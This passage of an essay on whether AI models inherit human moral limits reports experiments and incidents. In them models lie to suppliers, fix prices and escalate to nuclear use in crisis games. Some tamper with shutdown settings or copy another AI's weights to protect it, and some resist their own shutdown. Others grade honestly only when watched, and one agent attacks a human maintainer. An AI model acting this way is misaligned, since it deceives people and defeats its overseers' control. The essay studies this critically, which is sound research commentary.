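People also falsify records for reasons of conscience. Some officials forged papers for refugees during the Second World War, and writers rightly admire them for it. A model that has learned from such stories may have inherited both a moral limit and the idea that a good enough cause excuses a lie. Amodei's worry about models taking moral ideas too far therefore looks reasonable. However, Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models prioritize and didn't search as hard for the equivalents in other companies' models.

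### A vending business told to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business, has models run a simulated vending machine for a year and instructs them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 took this literally. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters".

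Claude World reports that it also falsely told a supplier it was a loyal customer who bought only from them, and got a 40 per cent price cut. In a version with competing machines, it wrote to a rival proposing that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Inc. reports that it deliberately steered rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret.

Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as deceptive and power-seeking. It reports that Opus 4.8 gave up all the misconduct except price-fixing, which it did less often, but was also worse at running the business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 partly reversed the improvement. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against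 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In the simulation where models competed with each other, GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to collude.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors and broke 11 truces with rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to an account quoted in Reece (2026).

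People in business do these things too. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy to raise prices. The models seem to have learned how businesspeople cheat as well as how they deal honestly, and the instruction to maximise the balance led them to cheat.

The models' written reasons reveal more than their prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, turned down a cartel because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Opus 4.8, weighing a similar offer, wrote, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" It concluded that the rules allowed it and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. Andon Labs thinks that when Opus 4.8 did refuse, it was mostly out of fear of the consequences. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning resembles the shame rule in the treasurer example, and Opus 4.8's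 resembles the cost rule. Written reasoning may not show what drives a model, but a developer who wants restraint to last when no one is watching would much prefer Sonnet 4.5's.

Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting price-fixing as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, however, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. An equally simple explanation is that people treat insurance fraud as a crime but lying about a rival supplier's quote as bargaining.

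### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this partly to a moral taboo. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested whether models share this taboo. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers showing how extreme each one was.

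At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The options included eight ways to give ground, starting with a minimal concession, but no model ever chose one.

All-out war was much rarer. Claude never started one, and Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule meant to imitate accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. The models seem to have a limit, but it is all-out war rather than the first use of nuclear weapons.

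GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons far more often when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games it used them 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Even then, it described its strikes as limited to military targets and tried to avoid cities, whereas Gemini explicitly threatened the enemy's population. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than a prohibition, though he can't check this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

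How people compare with models depends on which people are studied. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found that officials and officers who played American crisis games during the Cold War were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which earlier models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

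The models therefore behaved more like members of the public answering a survey, who also risk nothing, than like the officials in Pauly's games. Payne suggests that the taboo may rest partly on fear, which models lack. He also points to the large literature in which Cold War strategists treated tactical weapons as usable. He allows that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, since no crisis has yet pushed leaders hard enough to break it. My guess is that fear matters most. Kennedy and Khrushchev had families within range of the missiles, but a language model can be trained on everything they wrote in October 1962 and still be in no danger.

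### Staged scenes and suspicious models

Critics have a good case that these experiments prompt models to play a role. The blackmail scenario supplies a secret, a villain and a deadline, so blackmail is the obvious next step in the story. Payne's models played the roles they were given. Claude justified one threat by writing, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." A model told to do whatever it takes might reasonably interpret that as a request from its employer to act ruthlessly.

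Lynch and colleagues concede much of this. They searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave and adjusted the details to suit particular models, so their rates can't be used to forecast behavior or rank models fairly. Their transcripts do show that finished models can do these things. The low rates in *Instrumental Choices* are a better guide to ordinary office work, and they suggest that the staging accounts for much of the misconduct elsewhere.

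Role-play is a weaker excuse for a language model than for an actor. If the persona selection model is right, the helpful assistant is also a role, and a language model that plays a ruthless trader when told to maximise profit in a simulation may do the same for a real company that gives it that instruction, which is a common one for employers to give.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be an evaluation. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show that the suspicion affected its behavior. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear signs of such suspicion in 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in one of the 11. Neither count includes suspicions that a model didn't write down.

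Suspecting that a situation isn't real can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it wrote that it was in a test, while Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". That reasoning would excuse the behaviour only if models could reliably recognise a simulation. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model finding a nearly empty database during training and wondering whether it was in a test, but real databases are sometimes empty too. An agent that ignores moral limits whenever it thinks it is in a simulation could do a great deal of harm if it is wrong even once.

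### Conduct in real use

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no cases of this sort of misconduct in real use, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). By the summer of 2026 there was at least one. Lynch and colleagues report that a human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected a change offered by an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Volunteers who maintain free software have long received similar abuse from people whose work they rejected, and much of it is on the public internet for models to learn from.

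Models also run real shops. The first was a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its main fault was that it was too generous. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes. Models may behave differently with real customers, who can complain to the shopkeeper, than with simulated ones, but Sonnet 3.7 was also a much earlier model than those that formed cartels.

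The largest record of restraint concerns coding. Anthropic reran 9,000 past requests from its own staff on Claude Opus 4.6, and its checks flagged no sabotage. An audit of the model's early use inside the company found none either. If the checks would have caught any sabotage in the rerun, the true rate is unlikely to be above about one in 3,000 requests. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, quotes Anthropic's broader conclusion that it found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model.

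The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated a customer over a Snickers bar and altered the records of a fraud in 8 of 20 runs, but took none of the forbidden shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. A model asked to fix a bug seldom has anything to gain from sabotage, so 9,000 such requests mostly show how it behaves without that incentive.

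## Experiments on group loyalty: whom an AI's copied morality protects

Human moral limits usually apply more strongly to some people than to others. In parochial morality, moral concern is strong inside one's own group and weak or absent outside it. A soldier, for example, may share his last rations with his platoon and burn a village the same afternoon. A language model that copies human morality may copy this boundary too, and people could then rely on its restraint only if it treated them as part of its group.

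### How people favour their own

In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then split points worth money between two others, knowing only which groups they belonged to. In one set of options, the choices ranged from 19 points for a boy in his own group and 25 for a boy in the other to 7 points and 1 point respectively. The first option gave both recipients more, but the second put his own group ahead. The boys tended to favour putting their own group ahead, although the groups had only just formed and the boys gained nothing themselves.

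Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled many later experiments in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014) and found that people were more generous to their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. This means that a random person dealing with an insider would be more generous than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations in settings such as dictator games and 0.42 where the players depended on one another. The overall difference came from extra kindness to insiders rather than hostility to outsiders.

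Generosity and hostility may still have a common origin. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups whose members were either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruists gave up resources to help their group. Tolerant members gained from trade with other groups, while hostile members did not. Only hostile altruists went to war. They did badly within their own group, because they gave up resources, lost trade and sometimes died in battle. But groups with more of them tended to win wars, and the winners' children replaced the losers. Neither trait could spread alone, since hostile members who were selfish lost trade without winning wars, and altruists who were tolerant gave up resources without fighting. The simulated populations mostly settled into either peace among selfish, tolerant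 members or frequent war among hostile altruists.

The evolutionary model shows only that the two traits could have evolved together, and researchers disagree about how common war was among early humans. Language models are not selected through war, so they would have to pick up the combination from human writing.

Animals are the extreme case, because they can neither retaliate nor argue. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly without ill will, and many of the same people love their dogs. The tendency to rank humans above animals seems to be partly learned. Matti Wilks and colleagues found in 2021 that children aged five to nine were less likely than adults to choose saving one person over several dogs.

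Moral concern has also widened. According to Gallup, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. However, world meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, so people's written principles have changed more than their treatment of animals. A model trained on human writing might learn the principles, the practice, or the habit of professing principles without following them.

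### Whom a model might count as "us"

An AI persona could inherit parochial morality in at least three ways, which predict different behaviour. It might speak as a member of humanity and count humans as "us", since nearly all the characters it learned from were human. Claude's reference to "our ancestors" in its answer about sugar is some evidence for this. It might instead identify as an AI and count other AIs as "us". Or it might learn how strong beings treat weak ones, and treat humans as humans treat other species.

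| The persona | Choosing between equally good work by a human and an AI | Asked to help shut down another AI | As it becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts humans as "us" | Prefers the human's | Helps, as with any machine | Stays loyal to people, though perhaps to some more than others |
| Counts AIs as "us" | Prefers the AI's, even a rival company's | Resists more than it would resist a person's dismissal | Gives people less weight whenever AIs' interests conflict with theirs |
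| Treats humans as a weaker species | Prefers whichever is more useful | Does whatever suits its aims | Is kind to favourites and careless of the rest |

The second would be the easiest to mistake for harmless, because a model that favours AIs could still be polite and useful to people in any conversation without another AI. The third needn't involve any dislike of people, just as a builder can drain a pond without disliking the frogs in it.

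### Sentences that begin with "We are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had picked up the human habit of praising "us" and criticising "them". They had 77 models complete 2,000 sentences each, beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to classify the results as positive, neutral or negative.

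Of the 56 models that could simply continue the opening words, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". The odds that a sentence was positive were 1.93 times as high for "we", and the odds that it was negative were 2.15 times as high for "they". For example, if 30 per cent of the "they" sentences were positive, about 45 per cent of the "we" sentences would be. In human text from four pretraining datasets, the corresponding odds ratios were 1.68 and 1.70. Most models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

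Training data can change this bias quickly. Hu and colleagues further trained some of the older models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds that a sentence about "we" was positive rose from 1.86 to 4.61 times those for "they", and the odds that a sentence about "they" was negative rose from 1.83 to 6.5 times those for "we". When the researchers removed the positive "we" posts and the negative "they" posts before training the smallest GPT-2 model, its bias fell to about its original level or below, and its favouritism towards "we" almost disappeared.

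This is good evidence that models learn the form of parochial morality from text. It is weaker evidence about whom they would protect, because "we" in these sentences usually means some group of humans. One GPT-2 model wrote that "we" were "a group of talented young people". That fits a persona that speaks as a human, but a base model continuing a sentence is imitating whoever might have written it. The models also gave up nothing by writing kindly about "us", whereas the boys in Tajfel's experiments gave up points.

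### Preferring prose by machines

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, compared humans with AIs more directly. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write alternatives. Other models, or sometimes the same one, then chose between the two descriptions of each item. Thirteen research assistants also chose between descriptions, without knowing which ones humans had written. The table shows how often the models and the research assistants picked the AI-written description.

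| Item | Writer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For papers and films, people often liked the AI's version too, so quality may explain part of the models' preference. Quality is less likely to explain the result for products, where people mostly preferred the human's version but the models strongly preferred the AI's. Only six people judged each kind of item, though, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

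Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but the habit can still make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the first item 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the AI's version 90 per cent of the time. It would choose the AI's version only 58 per cent of the time overall. Some models may therefore have a stronger preference than the table shows.

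None of the models were told that a text was by an AI. They may have favoured AI text because it resembled their own writing, not out of loyalty to AIs. After critics raised a similar point, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accepted that models might be reacting to an "AI style" and letting it improve their view of the product. They replied that this would harm human sellers just as much. That's true, but a preference for a style is much less dangerous than loyalty to other AIs. Human sellers can copy a style, and there is little reason to expect that liking it would lead a model to hide evidence to protect another AI.

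Other research supports the simpler explanation that models favour familiar text. Koki Wataoka and colleagues reported in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that models gave unusually high scores to text they found predictable, whether or not they had written it. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, but this doesn't refute the simpler explanation, because recognition and familiarity usually go together.

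Models' preference for their own work hasn't faded as they have improved. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater ability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

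Epoch's finding is about a model's own work, so it could reflect pride of authorship, poor judgement or familiar style. A researcher could test for loyalty to AIs by asking a model to score the same text twice, labelled once as a human's work and once as the work of another company's AI. If only style matters, the scores should match, but a model that is loyal to other AIs should score the text higher under the AI label, even if a human wrote it.

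### Putting prices on lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure models' values, including how they value humans and AIs. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. More capable models' choices fitted such a scale better, which the researchers took as a sign that coherent values emerge as models grow.

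To compare lives, they modelled the value of saving *N* people from group *X* with a logarithm. If the slope *a* is the same for every group, the formula and the resulting exchange rate are

$$U_X(N)=a\ln N+b_X\qquad\frac{N_X}{N_Y}=e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain humans.

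The method behind these figures can turn a slight preference into an extreme exchange rate, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that an AI counts AIs as "us". An exchange rate of ten to one means that the gap between *b* for the two countries is 2.3 times *a*, which is also the extra value the model places on saving ten people instead of one. If the model values saving ten people only slightly more than saving one, a slight preference between countries is enough to produce the same exchange rate.

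People are also poor at scaling their concern to the number at stake. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The amount per bird was about 90 times higher for the smallest group than for the largest because people were insensitive to the numbers, not because they valued those birds more. A model might have inherited this insensitivity rather than a ranking of nations.

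Forced choices are another problem, because a model that values all lives equally still has to name one option, and the wording or order may decide which. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position, but this doesn't remove every effect of wording. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions about values changed with the format of the question. It's also unclear how a model interprets a question about an AI's wellbeing. Finally, the choices were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what a model would do if a real person were in danger.

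GPT-4o ranked American lives below those in poorer countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan, which is hard to explain by simple inheritance. An American company trained the model on largely English text, so ordinary in-group bias would have produced the reverse. If the ranking is more than an artefact, it looks like a humane principle, concern for the disadvantaged, applied to the worth of a life, which few supporters of that principle would do.

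### Protecting another model from shutdown

The most direct test of loyalty between AIs came from Dawn Song and colleagues in 2026. In their scenarios, a model at a fictional company evaluates another AI or manages its files, and doing the job faithfully will lead to the other AI's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected the other AI without being asked to. The models were given no information about the other AI except that it existed and how their past interactions with it had gone.

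*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes what seven of the models did. Some raised a poorly performing AI's scores above the shutdown threshold, while others tampered with shutdown settings or moved the other AI's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal.

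The models were acting on what would happen to the other AI rather than judging its prose, so familiar style can't explain this. Nor were they just pursuing a task too eagerly. Google DeepMind researchers had found in March that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts didn't stress the importance of reaching a goal, but Song told Kahn that her prompts contained no language stressing a goal.

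But the experiment did not put a human in the other AI's place, and Song said her team had not yet studied whether models would do the same to save a person's job. People often write a generous review for a colleague in trouble, and a model that had learned to do so might do it for anyone it worked with. Every model gave some protection even to AIs that had been uncooperative, but much more to trusted partners. Similarly, in the pooled human experiments, favouritism was strongest among people who depended on one another. If a model protected a human colleague equally, its loyalty would be to workmates, and only a larger effect for AIs would support the idea that it is loyal to AIs in particular.

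Song's team also lists role-playing, patterns from training data and an overextended idea of harm as possible explanations. The last explanation fits Claude Haiku 4.5 well. In the constitution for its models, Anthropic tells them not to help harm "others", apparently meaning humans, and promises to try to preserve the weights of retired models. These two passages could easily lead a model to treat deleting an AI as a serious harm.

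Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another AI was present (31 per cent of the time) than when it was alone (1 per cent). Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other AI would "lose its partner". Parents and soldiers give similar reasons for staying alive, and we admire them for it, but the same concern for others would give an AI a reason to resist human control.

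Whatever its cause, this protectiveness makes AI auditors less useful. The models in these experiments protected AIs they knew only from past dealings, so a club's AI auditor might cover for an AI treasurer even if the two weren't copies with the same aims.

### Whose approval matters

Wanting approval restrains an agent only if it cares about the approver. A farmer who would be ashamed if his neighbours caught him cheating feels no such shame in front of his pigs. So even if a model has something like Approval Reward, the proposed drive to do what admired people would approve of, the effect depends on whom the model admires. A model that counts humans as "us" would be troubled by the thought of their disapproval even when no one was watching, but one that admires other AIs might feel proud of deceiving a human on their behalf.

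Some models in Song's experiments graded the other AI honestly when they thought people were watching, and cheated for it when they thought nobody was. This looks more like fear of getting caught than shame in front of people. But a person might do the same to protect a friend from an employer she otherwise respects, so this behavior doesn't prove that the models discounted humans in general.

There is much less evidence on whether models would treat people as a weaker species. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Evolution gave living things drives to compete for the resources they need to stay alive. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from text without acquiring such drives, because they produce answers for others and get their goals from users' prompts. On this account, a model might describe how people treat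 livestock and still have no reason to treat anyone that way, because it doesn't need meat or pasture.

That removes hunger as a motive, but a user can still supply others. People often harm animals as a side effect of building roads or growing soya, and a model told to build something as cheaply as possible could harm people in the same way. Song's models also acted to protect another AI when no prompt had told them to. Heylighen could reply that they were playing a part they had found in text. That may be right, but they still put the part ahead of the user's task.

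### Moral ideas taken too far

A model could include humans in its moral concern and still harm them by taking a moral idea further than people do. Amodei gives the example of an AI that exterminates humanity because people eat animals. He regards this as one of several strange states of mind, distinct from power-seeking, that could lead to the same result.

People slaughter about ten land animals a year for each person alive, or 800 over a life of 80 years. Suppose a farm animal's suffering is one-hundredth as bad as a human death. The average person would then be responsible for harm equivalent to eight human deaths, and an agent that simply added up harm could conclude that the world would be better without people.

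Many people accept the first steps of the argument, but almost nobody accepts the last. Animal campaigners ask people to change their diet. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks only that people stop having children. Some people reject the last step because they follow a rule against killing that doesn't depend on the total. Others love particular people, or distrust any argument that justifies a massacre. Both the argument and these reasons for rejecting its last step appear in the text that models learn from, so a model that imitates people accurately should reject it too.

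An AI that training has made more consistent than people might not hold back as they do. Rewarding a model for following arguments to their conclusions, or for reducing a measured harm, may make it more likely to act on an argument and weaken the scruples that would restrain a person. Experiments have so far shown only mild versions of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged research that it considered wrong, and Claude models mislabelled transcripts to protect refusals they agreed with. Both cases involved deception for a cause rather than violence, and deception was a much easier way for the models to act on their objections than exterminating anyone.

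The outright refusals Carlsmith proposes would help here, because a rule against killing doesn't weaken as the number of suffering animals grows. But if an agent gives the rule only finite weight and adds up the suffering of billions of animals, the total could outweigh the rule.

### Concern wider than the human norm

Training might also produce a model that is fairer to outsiders than most people are. Choi and Bowles's warriors gained territory for their children, but a language model has no children, territory or ancestral enemies. It learns from human writing that includes the parable of the Good Samaritan and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that writing is probably more impartial than the people who wrote it were in their own lives. Developers can then select for the best of it, which nobody can do with a human upbringing.

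Some evidence suggests that selection works. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, models trained on human preferences tended to show less favouritism towards "we" and less hostility towards "they" than their base models. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in how positively the models wrote about the two groups, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered.

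These tests measured words and stated choices. A model would give stronger evidence of impartiality if it gave up something it was working for to help an outsider, and did so as readily for a human as for an AI. But even impartiality has a drawback for humans if AIs have interests that count. Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it. If AI systems together ever ran 80 billion copies, an agent that gave every copy and every person equal weight would give the world's eight billion people one-eleventh of the total weight.

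People might therefore be safer with an AI that had a special duty to them and was also decent to everyone else. Many human roles work like this. A nurse owes more to the patients on her ward than to those in the next hospital, and people don't consider this bigotry, but she isn't allowed to steal the other hospital's medicine for them.
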